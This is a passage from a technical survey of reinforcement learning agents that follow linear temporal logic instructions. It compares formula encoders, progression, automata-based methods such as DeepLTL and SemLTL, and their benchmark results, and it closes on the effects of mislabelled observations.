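Vaezipoor and colleagues tried two common recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, which read such a sequence symbol by symbol. But a sequence doesn't directly show which operator applies to which part, so they also tried a graph neural network, which works on the formula's syntax tree. The tree for T has U at its root. The left branch is ¬, with b below it, and the right branch is ∧, with r and F below it and g below F.

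Every node in the tree has an embedding of 32 numbers, which initially represents only the node's own symbol. The network then updates all the nodes at once, using the rule

new xᵥ = tanh( Σ Wₖ [xᵤ, oᵤ] )

The sum runs over the node v and its children u. The bracket joins the current embedding xᵤ to a fixed code oᵤ for the symbol at u, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. The network learns the matrix Wₖ, which depends only on whether u is v itself, v's only child, v's left child or v's right child. Left and right need different matrices because r U g and g U r mean different things.

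After one update, the root of T has information about ¬ and ∧. The second update adds information about b, r and F, and the third adds g. The network performs eight updates and passes the root's final embedding to the policy. It uses the same four matrices for every formula, so it processes a new formula as a new arrangement of the operators and propositions it was trained on.

Eight updates carry information across at most eight edges. In a sequence such as F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F(p₃ ∧ …))), each goal is two edges deeper than the previous one, so only the first four can influence the policy. Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit but saw no harm from it in their experiments. Progression keeps shortening the formula, and the goals that matter soonest tend to be near the root. Still, an agent with this encoder can't plan for a fifth goal until it has completed the first.

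### Pretraining on formulas alone

An untrained agent has to learn what formulas mean and how to move around at the same time, from the same rewards. Vaezipoor and colleagues separated these two tasks with LTLBootcamp, an environment with only one state. Each action names a proposition, which becomes the label. Because the state never changes, the agent can improve only by reading the formula.

With the discount factor of 0.9 used in LTLBootcamp, choosing r and then g completes task T on the second step for a discounted reward of 0.9. Choosing g first wastes a step and lowers the reward to 0.81, while choosing b first earns −1. Once the agent stops improving, only its formula network moves to the real environment, where training continues. Vaezipoor and colleagues gave the agent no hidden layers outside the formula network so that as much of the learning as possible would happen in the part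 they kept.

Pretraining sped up learning with both the graph network and the GRU, although it hardly changed the graph network's final scores on ordinary tasks. It doesn't teach LTL in general, because the formulas come from the same distribution as the later tasks and every label contains exactly one proposition. An agent therefore can't learn from LTLBootcamp that an overlap of red and green completes T in a single step.

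*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* tested what to do with the formula network after pretraining it in the bootcamp, in a setting where the agent also had to learn its event detectors. Leaving the network unchanged worked best. It made learning more stable while the detectors were still unreliable.

### The locking doors

Vaezipoor and colleagues use a small grid with two rooms to show why the policy should see the whole formula. One room has a blue square and a red square, and the other has a blue square and a green square. Each door locks once the robot enters, so the robot can visit only one room. The task is equally likely to be F(b ∧ F r) or F(b ∧ F g).

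For a myopic agent, the next subgoal is b in both tasks. Because it receives the same input either way, it enters the room with the red square with the same probability q whichever task it has. It succeeds with probability q on the first task and 1 − q on the second, so its average success rate is

½ q + ½ (1 − q) = ½

No value of q improves on this, so more training can't help.

An agent that sees the whole formula receives a different input for each task, so it can learn which door each one requires. Once it is in the room with the red square, it can complete F(b ∧ F r) but not F(b ∧ F g), so entering that room is valuable only for the first task. In the experiment, LTL2Action learned to solve both tasks consistently, while the myopic policy succeeded half the time.

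*Jaxolotl* includes a longer version of this test. The agent chooses between two one-way conveyor belts and then has to reach k goals in order. Both belts pass the first k − 1 goals, but only one leads to the last. When k was greater than 1, two methods that pursue one subgoal at a time, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL, succeeded in 50% of episodes. Methods that receive the whole task generally kept high success rates up to k = 32.

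An agent needs information about later parts of its task to plan ahead, but even an agent that sees the whole task has to learn through trial and error that this information matters. In another *Jaxolotl* environment, entering a purple zone removes every green zone for the rest of the episode, so a robot that needs green later must stay off purple now. The two subgoal methods completed 70.0% and 66.9% of tasks. StructLTL and DeepLTL, which see more of the task, completed 92.7% and 83.6%. But SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, completed only 67.5% although it also sees the whole task, and LTL2Action had trouble learning at all.

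### Tests on new formulas

The main experiments took place in LetterWorld, a grid of 7 by 7 squares. Twelve letters appear twice each, on 24 of the 49 squares, and the agent sees the whole grid. There were two families of tasks:

- Partially ordered tasks combine one to four sequences of letters, each one to five letters long. The agent must follow the order within a sequence but can switch between sequences. Some steps accept either of two letters.
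- Avoidance tasks combine one or two sequences of up to three goals, with a different letter to avoid before each goal. An example with two goals is ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)).

The first family contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks and the second more than 970 million. Training lasted 20 million steps, so even with a new formula at every step, the agent would have seen a negligible part of the first family. Almost every partially ordered task in the tests was therefore new to it. However, the same templates generated the training and test tasks, so the tests included no formulas with a different structure, such as ones containing X.

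Two comparison agents are especially informative. The first doesn't use progression. Its GRU reads the original formula throughout the episode, and a second recurrent network has to remember what has happened. The second agent is myopic and doesn't see the formula. For each letter, it receives a label showing whether reaching that letter now would advance the task, violate it or make no difference.

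The table gives results for avoidance tasks, averaged over 30 training runs with different random seeds and 100 test episodes per run. The first number is the total reward, and the number in brackets is the discounted return.

| Agent | Same sizes as in training | Deeper: one sequence of six goals | Wider: three sequences of two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression, pretrained | 0.97 (0.65) | 0.99 (0.35) | 0.64 (0.18) |
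| Graph network with progression | 0.98 (0.66) | 0.98 (0.33) | 0.57 (0.14) |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 (0.63) | 0.42 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.25) |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 (0.22) | −0.03 (−0.01) | −0.35 (−0.16) |
| Myopic agent | 0.88 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.11) |

The total reward is the share of tasks completed minus the share violated, and tasks that run out of time count as 0. The GRU without progression scored 0.32, so it completed between 32% and 66% of its tasks. With progression, it completed between 89% and 95%. On the wider tasks, the agent without progression violated more formulas than it completed.

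The formulas here get deeper or wider without getting longer. No letter appears twice in an avoidance task, so two sequences of three goals already use all 12 letters, as do one sequence of six and three sequences of two. All three kinds of formula have 29 symbols before simplification, not counting brackets. The last two columns therefore test whether an agent can handle a familiar amount of material in an unfamiliar arrangement. The graph network was almost perfect on deeper formulas, but every agent did much worse on wider ones.

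The larger partially ordered tasks really were longer, with up to 210 symbols compared with 75 in training. These tasks can't be violated, so the total reward is simply the share completed:

| Agent | Same sizes as in training | Sequences of 15 steps | Twelve sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| GRU with progression | 100% | 29% | 99% |
| GRU without progression | 87% | 3% | 54% |
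| Myopic agent | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The eight-edge limit may partly explain why the graph network handled long sequences much better than the GRU. The GRU reads all 15 steps, which is longer than any sequence it trained on. The graph network can't read past the fourth step, so the part it reads looks much like the formulas it trained on. Its 97% result shows that it can work through a long task a few goals at a time, but not that it plans all 15 steps together.

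Completion rates don't show how quickly an agent finishes. On partially ordered tasks of ordinary size, the myopic agent usually finished but took more steps than the graph network. Its discounted return was 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the graph network. With LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, these returns correspond to finishing after about 15 and 12 steps.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that steers and accelerates on a walled plane with eight coloured circles. Its avoidance tasks had at most two goals. Both versions of the graph network solved almost all the tasks, while the myopic agent and the GRU without progression often ran out of time. These results show that the approach works with continuous movement, but the tasks were too short to show whether it also works for long ones.

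New letters are harder than new formulas, because the usual code for a letter carries no information about letters the agent hasn't met. In a small additional experiment, Vaezipoor and colleagues gave each letter a random list of three numbers and used the same list on the grid and in the formula, so the agent could learn to match the two. After training on 12 letters, the agent had an average return of 0.67 on tasks in which half the letters were new and 0.61 when all of them were, compared with −0.37 for random actions.

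### How much of the gain comes from progression?

The two GRU agents provide the closest thing to a direct test of progression as memory. The one that reads the residual formula earns a total reward of 0.89, far more than the other's 0.32. The myopic agent's 0.88 also supports progression, because its notes about each letter come from progressing the formula. Since this nearly matches the better GRU agent, an accurate record of what to do next seems to account for most of the gain in total reward. The discounted returns, 0.63 for the better GRU agent and 0.50 for the myopic one, suggest that the rest of the formula mainly helps the agent find shorter routes.

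But some of the gap between the two GRU agents could come from differences in training. The agent without progression had an extra recurrent layer to train and made fewer PPO updates. For each batch of 2,048 steps, it made four passes in groups of 1,024, or eight updates, while the agent with progression made eight passes in groups of 256, or 64 updates.

Progression also makes the formula easier to read. The agent with progression sees shorter formulas as it completes parts of a task, while the agent without it has to interpret the full original at every step. A cleaner experiment would give a third agent the original formula and an exact record of which parts it had completed. If that agent performed as well as the one with progression, the benefit would come from reliable memory, but if it did worse, some of the benefit would come from the shorter formulas.

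The results therefore give good evidence that an agent should receive the residual formula, and weaker evidence about why it helps. They also don't settle whether a better recurrent design could perform as well. Vaezipoor and colleagues based their GRU agent on *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020), but left out that method's most distinctive feature.

### Building a network in the shape of the formula

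Kuo and colleagues assemble a new network for every formula. Each operator and each proposition has its own small recurrent network, and the program connects copies of these networks in the shape of the syntax tree. Information passes down from each operator to its parts and back up, and the state of the root determines the action. Copies of the same small network share their learned weights, so the program can build a working network for a formula it has never seen. The small networks replace progression as the agent's memory.

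During training, an automaton evaluates the agent's actions, but the agent never observes the automaton. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each permitted action, or less if it stays in the same unfinished state. It receives 1 for completing the task and −1 for violating it.

Kuo and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, the agent simply writes a string of 15 symbols that must satisfy the formula. Most random formulas are too easy for this, so they kept only those that at most one string in a million satisfies. The second is a Minecraft-like grid. The table shows the share of new formulas that each agent executed without error:

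| Agent | Strings, formulas of training length | Strings, twice as long | Grid, formulas of training length | Grid, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90% | 39% | 67% | 57% |
| Formula read as a sequence | 74% | 23% | 59% | 31% |
| Tree-shaped, but without memory | 1% | 4% | 31% | 19% |
| No access to the formula | 15% | 12% | 48% | 31% |

An agent without progression needs memory. Removing the memory cut the success rate on strings from 90% to 1%, because the string tasks have no map to show the agent its progress. The tree shape also helps, especially with longer formulas. On the grid, an agent that never saw its formula still succeeded 48% of the time, so many of those tasks required little understanding of the formula.

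The agent also needed many training formulas. With 1,000, it executed 65% of new string formulas correctly, and with 10,000 it reached 90%. Kuo and colleagues extrapolated that about 24,000 would bring it close to 100%, but they didn't test this.

The GRU agent in the LTL2Action experiments resembles the second row of the table more than the first, so its score of 0.32 is weak evidence of how the full tree-shaped network would have done. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that the tree-shaped network has a practical disadvantage. It can't learn formulas in advance in a one-state bootcamp, because its parts learn about the formula and the environment together.

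### Transformers

A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads all the symbols of a formula at once. It uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each symbol's encoding should depend on every other symbol, however far apart they are in the tree. *Exploiting Transformer in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Motion Planning* (Zhang, Wang and Kan, 2022) uses a Transformer to encode residual formulas. Its method, T2TL, adds a second Transformer that summarises the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards. T2TL also uses the bootcamp from LTL2Action and updates the values of all the residual formulas together, much as LPOPL does.

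Experiments on three tasks compared T2TL with a pretrained graph network. In a small office grid, the formula Transformer alone learned about as quickly as the graph network, and adding the second Transformer made learning faster. On a larger 45-by-45 grid, the formula Transformer alone outperformed the graph network. In the environment with coloured zones, the full method was only competitive with it. The agents trained on each task separately, so these experiments measure how fast an agent learns a known formula but don't test whether it could follow a new one. The office results also come from only three random seeds.

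The office task shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on a decoration, d. Zhang and colleagues write the prohibition as ¬G d, which only requires the robot to be off the decorations at some point. Progression turns this into true on the first square without a decoration, and the prohibition no longer applies. They presumably meant G ¬d, but then the robot would never receive its reward, as with any permanent prohibition. The form ¬d U (coffee ∧ (¬d U office)) avoids both problems, and their task on the larger grid has this structure.

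### Opening lids and laptops

Some of the same researchers later applied progression to a robotic hand. The system in Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Task-Driven Diffusion-Based Policy with Affordance Learning for Generalizable Manipulation*, is called DART, and it handles objects with moving parts, such as toilet lids, taps and laptops. A Transformer encodes the residual formula, another component predicts where the hand should touch the object, and the policy produces each action by gradually refining random noise. For a toilet, the task is

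F(approached ∧ F(grasped ∧ F opened))

Here the objects are new, but the formula isn't. To see what the formula contributed, Zhang and colleagues removed its encoding and measured success on objects that the robot hadn't trained on:

| Object | With the formula | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet | 62.6% | 43.3% |
| Tap | 58.7% | 38.8% |
| Laptop | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Bin | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| Dispenser | 42.0% | 12.5% |
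| Box | 71.0% | 51.1% |

The formula helped considerably with four kinds of object and hardly at all with laptops and bins. It can't have given the robot much information, though, because there are only three possible residual formulas before the toilet task is complete. A counter from 1 to 3 would provide the same information. The experiment mostly shows that it helps the robot to know which stage it has reached.

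How the robot receives this information also seemed to matter. On unfamiliar taps, the Transformer version succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 34.7% for a version given the state of an automaton and 29.0% for one with a graph network. But the same paper gives different success rates for DART in two comparisons: 58.7% and 63.9% on unfamiliar taps, and 83.6% and 93.3% on familiar ones. Differences of a few points between encoders therefore mean little. In tests on a real arm and hand, DART opened laptops in 17 of 20 attempts without further training, while the best alternative succeeded in 10.

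### Which encoder is best?

The graph network was the best encoder in LetterWorld and the worst on taps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated updates may make the embeddings of different nodes too similar. The tasks are also very different. In LetterWorld, an encoder benefits from exploiting the structure shared by a huge number of formulas, but this does not help a robot that only ever sees three formulas.

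Graph networks can also have trouble with many formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) compared ways of encoding the "and", "or" and "not" combinations within a task. In a simulated warehouse, a graph network learned quickly at first, but its embeddings became unstable during training. A network that read the combinations as sequences failed when they became more complex. An encoder built around a standard form in which "or" joins groups of requirements connected by "and" worked better than both.

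Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to combine the advantages of both approaches. Their system, LOTUS, progresses the formula, turns it into a graph and processes the graph with a network that combines message passing and attention. LOTUS treats this formula network as a policy and trains it directly on the rewards, whereas the formula network in LTL2Action learns only through corrections passed back from the network that chooses actions. An additional training signal brings two embeddings closer if the situations they describe offer similar rewards and lead to similar situations.

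Zhang and colleagues report that LOTUS learned single tasks over 20% faster than most existing methods and generalised over 25% better to tasks with deeper sequences or more of them. T2TL and DART lacked this kind of test. However, Hao Zhang and Zhen Kan worked on all three Transformer systems, and *Jaxolotl*, which compares methods under identical conditions, includes none of them.

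## What can be done about tasks that never end?

LTL2Action rewards an agent when its formula progresses to true. The task G F r, which requires a robot to keep returning to red, never progresses to true, because each progression step leaves a formula equivalent to the original. The robot would therefore get no reward to learn from, whether it patrolled perfectly or stood still.

Researchers call G F r a recurrence task because something has to happen infinitely often. F G y, which requires the robot to eventually stay on yellow for good, is a persistence task and has the same problem. On a yellow square, progression turns it into G y ∨ F G y, which is equivalent to F G y because G y implies F G y.

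### Rewarding visits to marked states

A Büchi automaton with two states solves the problem for G F r. It moves to its accepting state whenever the label contains r and to the other state otherwise. It visits the accepting state infinitely often exactly when the robot visits red infinitely often. The agent can therefore earn a reward of 1 at each visit to the accepting state without the task having to finish.

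With ordinary discounting, this also encourages the robot to hurry. If γ = 0.94, returning to red every four steps gives a total discounted reward of about 3.6, and returning every ten steps gives about 1.2.

But the preference for frequent rewards can make the robot take risks. In an example from *DeepLTL*, the safe option always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. The risky option leads with probability 0.99 to a state that gives a reward at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With γ = 0.94, the safe option is worth 1/(1 − γ²), or about 8.6, and the risky one is worth 0.99/(1 − γ), or 16.5. For a task such as F g, a discount factor close enough to 1 removes this kind of bias. It doesn't help here, because the risky option earns rewards about twice as often however close γ is to 1.

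Eventual discounting fixes this problem by ignoring the steps between rewards, so both loops are worth the same and only the risk of the dead end matters. *DeepLTL* still uses ordinary discounting, to give the agent a reason to be quick. Abate and colleagues do the same and report that it gives a better training signal in practice. Their agents therefore don't strictly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

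### Guessing when a condition has begun to hold

Persistence tasks need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton, because no such automaton can recognise F G y. Suppose one could. If the robot stays on yellow for long enough, the automaton must visit an accepting state, because staying there forever would satisfy the formula. If the robot then steps off yellow once and returns for long enough, the automaton must visit an accepting state again, for the same reason. Repeating this forever gives a trace that leaves yellow infinitely often and still visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton accepts this trace, but the trace violates F G y.

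A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the problem by allowing a guess. It has two parts, and all its accepting states are in the second. Within each part, the label determines the next state. The automaton can move from the first part to the second only by a jump that reads no label, and it can never go back. For F G y, the automaton stays in the first part until it jumps, and the jump is a guess that the robot will stay on yellow from then on. If a later label lacks y, the guess was wrong and the run fails.

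In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the guess by taking the jump, which the program adds to its actions. The jump changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. If the agent jumps while it is still on white, it fails at once, but jumping late only misses some rewards, so it can wait until it is safely on yellow.

The agent can't see the future, so leaving the guess to it could lower the best achievable probability of success. Abate and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen with the automata that standard translations produce. They also explain why they don't use deterministic automata with more complicated acceptance conditions. For Rabin automata, no conversion to rewards guarantees that the policy earning the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and for parity automata the conversion is impractical.

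### Planning with labels to reach and avoid

An agent that receives new formulas also needs a description of the automaton's state that makes sense for tasks the agent hasn't seen. DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate, describes a state by the ways to satisfy the formula from it. A state number wouldn't work, because state 3 means something different in every automaton.

The program searches the automaton for every path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It then turns each path into a sequence of steps. Each step has a set of labels that move the automaton along the path and a set of labels to avoid because they lead elsewhere. For the robot's task ¬b U (r ∧ F g), on a grid where colours don't overlap, the sequence is:

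| Step | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {r} | {b} |
| 2 | {g} | nothing |

The sequence for G F b ∧ G F g alternates between blue and green forever, so the program cuts it off after a fixed number of rounds. One network encodes the sets of labels. A recurrent network then goes through the steps from last to first, so that it reads the most urgent step last.

During training, the agent practices on random short sequences and never sees a formula. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for hitting a label it should avoid. Training also produces a value function, which estimates how well the agent can carry out any given sequence from its current position. When the agent later receives a formula, the program lists the possible sequences and picks the one with the highest value. The program chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

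Comparing sequences this way helps when one route to success is dangerous. In one test, the robot had to reach green or yellow without touching blue first, and also visit magenta. The layout made green hard to reach safely. DeepLTL completed the task in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 50.2% for LTL2Action and 9.2% for GCRL-LTL, which chooses subgoals without accounting for what the robot must avoid on the way.

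GCRL-LTL was the only earlier method that could follow new formulas for never-ending tasks. On G F b ∧ G F g in the world of coloured zones, DeepLTL completed an average of 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL completed 3.1. On F G b, DeepLTL stayed in the blue zone for an average of 563 steps after its guess, and GCRL-LTL stayed for 266. The second comparison is less fair because GCRL-LTL has no action for guessing, so the researchers made the guess for it as soon as it entered the zone, whether or not it was ready to stop.

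DeepLTL's weakness is the search, because the program has to build the whole automaton and list all the paths before the agent can act. In the worst case, where every state leads to every other, an automaton with n states has about 2.7 × n! paths that never repeat a state, or nearly ten million for ten states.

### Bringing progression back

SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, avoids the search by using automata whose states consist of formulas. Each state has a main formula, which the program progresses in the usual way. For recurrence tasks, the state also has a breakpoint formula, which describes the goal of the current round. When the breakpoint formula progresses to true, the automaton signals a visit to an accepting state and resets the formula.

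For G F r, the main formula never changes and the breakpoint formula is F r:

| Step | Label | Breakpoint formula before | After progression | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | F r | F r | 0 |
| 1 | {r} | F r | true, then reset to F r | 1 |
| 2 | ∅ | F r | F r | 0 |
| 3 | {r} | F r | true, then reset to F r | 1 |

Every signal requires a visit to red. If the robot keeps visiting red, another signal eventually follows every reset. So there are infinitely many signals exactly when the trace satisfies G F r. Because F r is co-safe, the breakpoint formula splits the endless task into a series of finite tasks.

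For G F r, a single bit would work as well as a formula. A formula is more useful when each round has several stages, as in Abate and colleagues' example G F(y ∧ X y), which requires two yellow labels in a row, infinitely often. The breakpoint formula F(y ∧ X y) becomes y ∨ F(y ∧ X y) after the first yellow label. If the next label is also yellow, the formula becomes true. Otherwise, it returns to F(y ∧ X y).

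Their main example, F r ∧ F G y, has no breakpoint formula because nothing has to recur. It uses a guess instead:

| Event | Main formula afterwards | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Start | F r ∧ F G y | visit red, and eventually stay on yellow |
| Label {r} | F G y | red is done |
| Label {y} | F G y | the robot could still leave yellow |
| Guess | G y | the robot must stay on yellow from now on |
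| Label {y} | G y | the guess still holds, so the robot earns 1 |
| Label ∅ | false | the guess was wrong, so the robot earns −1 |

If the robot never leaves yellow, the case in the last row never occurs and the robot earns 1 at every step. The guess matters because progression can detect a failure of G y but not of F G y. After the guess, the automaton can therefore treat every step without a failure as a visit to an accepting state.

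The program needs only the current formulas to compute the next state, so it builds states as the robot reaches them. DeepLTL can't do this, because it has to work out where every path leads before it can choose one.

### Turning the formulas into numbers

LTL2Action has to learn what a formula's syntax tree means. SemLTL instead computes a fixed list of numbers from the formulas, and the policy learns to use them. One of these numbers, called trueness, roughly measures how close a formula is to being satisfied. SemLTL computes it by treating each temporal part as an independent true-or-false variable and finding the share of combinations that make the formula true.

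F r ∧ F G y has two such parts, F r and F G y. Only one of the four combinations of truth values makes both true, so the formula's trueness is 0.25. After the robot reaches red, only F G y remains, and the trueness rises to 0.5 because one of its two possible values is true. The policy receives the change in trueness that each label would cause. At the start, {r} gets 0.25 and {y} gets 0, so red would make progress and yellow would not. After the guess, a label without yellow turns G y into false and gets −0.5.

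Trueness ignores what the temporal parts of a formula mean, so the contradictory formula F r ∧ G ¬r also scores 0.25, as Abate and colleagues acknowledge. Equivalent formulas can receive different scores. After the robot reaches red, the rules turn F(r ∧ F g) into F g ∨ F(r ∧ F g), which scores 0.75. The equivalent formula F g scores 0.5, the same as the original task, so a program that fully simplified the result would hide the robot's progress.

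A second group of features looks further ahead. For each pair of propositions p and q, the program progresses the formula through {p} and then measures how much q matters to the remaining formula. In F r ∧ F G y, this shows that yellow will matter after red. Abate and colleagues tested these features on a version of the problem with the locking doors. The agent succeeded half the time without the features and learned the best policy with them.

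However, the features for pairs leave out the order of later goals. For example, the definitions imply that F(r ∧ F(g ∧ F y)) and F(r ∧ F(y ∧ F g)) start with exactly the same feature values. On its way to red, a SemLTL agent therefore can't tell whether green or yellow comes next, so it can't choose the red zone closest to the next goal. DeepLTL's sequences keep the order of these goals.

### How well does it work?

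Abate and colleagues compared the three methods on LetterWorld's grid and in a harder version of the world with coloured zones, with eight colours instead of four. They took some small tasks from earlier work and added families of larger ones. Local-safety tasks offer several alternative sequences of goals, with something different to avoid before each goal. Global-safety tasks have one thing to avoid throughout. In reactive tasks, certain events create new duties. Each result averages five training runs with 500 test episodes per run. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

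| Tasks that end | States in the full automaton | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, small | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4.1 |
| Letters, local safety | 233 | 57% | timed out | 99% | 5.4 |
| Letters, global safety | 1,072 | 12% | timed out | 91% | 6.8 |
| Letters, reactive | 300 | 74% | timed out | 100% | 2.8 |
| Zones, small | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% | 3.4 |
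| Zones, local safety | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% | 5.1 |
| Zones, global safety | 1,162 | 39% | timed out | 79% | 6.7 |
| Zones, reactive | 107 | 74% | timed out | 98% | 3.0 |

The state counts are averages. "Timed out" means DeepLTL hadn't produced its first action after 600 seconds. On the global-safety tasks with letters, SemLTL built fewer than seven of the 1,072 states on average, because an episode follows only one route through the automaton.

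When DeepLTL finished its search, it did about as well as SemLTL or slightly better, so SemLTL's main advantage is that it can start large tasks at all. The size of the automaton doesn't fully predict when DeepLTL fails, because the number of paths matters more than the number of states. DeepLTL timed out on some reactive zone tasks whose automata had 28 states on average, but handled the local-safety tasks with 83.

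For tasks that never end, the measure is the average number of visits to accepting states. LTL2Action can't be used on these tasks. On patrols with letters, SemLTL averaged 1.83 visits and DeepLTL 1.78, a difference well within the variation between training runs. When the robot had to complete a sequence of five zones and stay in a given zone, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits in episodes of up to 5,000 steps, and DeepLTL averaged 914. On the largest reactive tasks, DeepLTL timed out again.

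These averages combine speed and reliability. An average of 2,503 could mean that the robot spends half of every episode in the right zone, or that it spends nearly the whole episode there in half the episodes and fails in the rest. A finite test also can't show that a robot would continue forever.

### Why does LTL2Action do worse than in its own paper?

Vaezipoor and colleagues found that LTL2Action's graph network completed at least 98% of the avoidance tasks in LetterWorld. In later experiments on tasks with one sequence of three goals, it completed only 72% in *DeepLTL*'s tests and 73% in those of Abate and colleagues. For a sequence of six goals with things to avoid, *DeepLTL* reports 13%, although the network was almost perfect on such tasks in the original experiments.

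Shorter training can't be the whole explanation. *DeepLTL* used 15 million steps instead of 20 million, but Abate and colleagues used 20 million on the letter grid. Pretraining is also an unlikely cause, because the original graph network did just as well without it.

The training formulas explain part of the difference. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained on tasks that combined several sequences and tested on the same kinds of task. For the letter grid, Abate and colleagues trained LTL2Action on single sequences such as ¬a U (c ∧ (¬d U e)), which contain neither F nor "or". One of their test tasks is

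F((a ∨ c ∨ j) ∧ F b) ∧ F(c ∧ F d) ∧ F k

LTL2Action completed it 48% of the time. An agent that learns what operators mean from experience can't be expected to understand operators it has rarely or never seen. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* makes the same point and gives LTL2Action more varied formulas from the start of training. Methods that first translate the formula into an automaton don't have this problem, because the translation handles the operators.

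This doesn't explain the 73%, because that task has the same form as the training formulas. LTL2Action's results on it varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which suggests that training was unstable. The comparison with zones is fairer, because LTL2Action trained on the same formulas as SemLTL except for the never-ending ones. It still completed only 52% of the small tasks, while SemLTL completed 92%.

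This is not evidence against progression itself, because for tasks that end, SemLTL has no breakpoint formula, and both SemLTL and LTL2Action track the task by progressing a single formula. They differ in how they turn that formula into numbers and how they train. The results suggest that SemLTL's features are easier to learn from than a syntax tree, but the size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers retrained LTL2Action.

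### When several things are true at once

DeepLTL and its successor, StructLTL, both follow paths through an automaton but describe the steps differently. DeepLTL lists complete labels, which becomes awkward when many propositions can be true together. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the instruction "a but not c" covers four labels that DeepLTL has to learn separately: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. StructLTL, presented in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaces the list with the formula a ∧ ¬c. Its policy also uses attention to account for later steps, giving less weight to those further ahead.

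The short formulas make it easier for an agent to handle new combinations of familiar propositions. In a simulated warehouse, a robot carries crates and vases between regions. The agents trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions and were tested on conditions that joined three. One task was to carry a crate and a vase into region A together and then put both down there. StructLTL completed it 96% of the time and DeepLTL 4%.

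GenZ-LTL takes the opposite approach to planning by giving its policy only the current subgoal, meaning what to reach next and what to avoid meanwhile. In the zone world, it also rearranges the sensor readings into one set for zones to reach and another for zones to avoid, so the policy can treat every colour the same way. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which introduced the method, GenZ-LTL completed 89% to 98% of episodes on eight zone tasks, compared with 0% to 24% for DeepLTL.

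StructLTL's experiments give a different picture. They use the warehouse and the zone world in which entering purple removes the green zones:

| Tasks | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three zone tasks that require planning around purple | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |
| Five other zone tasks | 85–96% | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| Ten warehouse tasks | 52–99% | 6–99% | 80–99% |

If the task is to visit both purple and green, the robot has to visit green first. GenZ-LTL can't determine this from a single subgoal, and succeeded 51% of the time. StructLTL can compare the two orders with its value function, and succeeded 95% of the time. GenZ-LTL was at a disadvantage in the warehouse because its way of rearranging sensor readings doesn't work there, since it requires the same kind of reading for every proposition.

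Focusing on one subgoal has benefits where planning ahead isn't necessary. GenZ-LTL took fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight zone tasks when it succeeded. It also patrolled between red, green and yellow better, completing 4.4 rounds in 1,000 steps, compared with 3.1 for StructLTL and 2.2 for DeepLTL. But StructLTL was better at staying in one zone (F G r), averaging 646 visits to accepting states, compared with 563 for DeepLTL and 412 for GenZ-LTL.

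To get its extra information, StructLTL builds the whole automaton and lists the paths through it before the agent acts, as DeepLTL does. For warehouse tasks with up to 12 goals in sequence, building the automaton took less than half a second. But StructLTL uses the same path search as DeepLTL, so tasks with very many paths could stop it in the same way. SemLTL avoids this work by building only the states the agent reaches. It therefore can't list complete paths, and its policy has to rely on a rougher summary of what lies ahead.

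## What happens when the labels or the task are uncertain?

The methods so far assume that the labels are correct and that the formula expresses what the user wants. The proof that an agent needs no memory beyond the environment state and the residual formula also assumes correct labels. Real detectors make mistakes, and people give ambiguous instructions.

### Why a wrong label has lasting effects

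Suppose the robot has the task T = ¬b U (r ∧ F g) and is standing on white when its detector wrongly reports red. The formula progresses to F g, so the robot heads for green without having visited red. No later label can correct the mistake, because r doesn't appear in F g. When the robot reaches green, the formula becomes true and the program records a success. Progression discards past labels to keep the agent's memory small, so the agent also loses evidence that could reveal the error.

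The effect of an error depends on the current formula:

| Error | If the formula is T | If the formula is F g |
|---|---|---|
| False r | becomes F g, so the robot skips red | none |
| False b | becomes false, so the robot gives up | none |
| False g | none | becomes true, so the robot stops early |
| Missed r | stays T, so the robot has to visit red again | none |
| Missed b | stays T, so the robot continues a failed task | none |
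| Missed g | none | stays F g, so the robot has to visit green again |

The robot can often recover from a missed r or g by repeating the visit. But if it misses red and then crosses blue, T becomes false even though the robot has done nothing wrong.

If a detector independently gives a false report with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of these errors may be harmless. If the robot reaches red after 12 steps, a false r matters only during those steps, and the chance of one is about 1.2%. Even then, the robot may still complete the task if it happens to cross red on its way to green. But a false b at any step would violate a permanent prohibition such as G ¬b, so these errors would end the task in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

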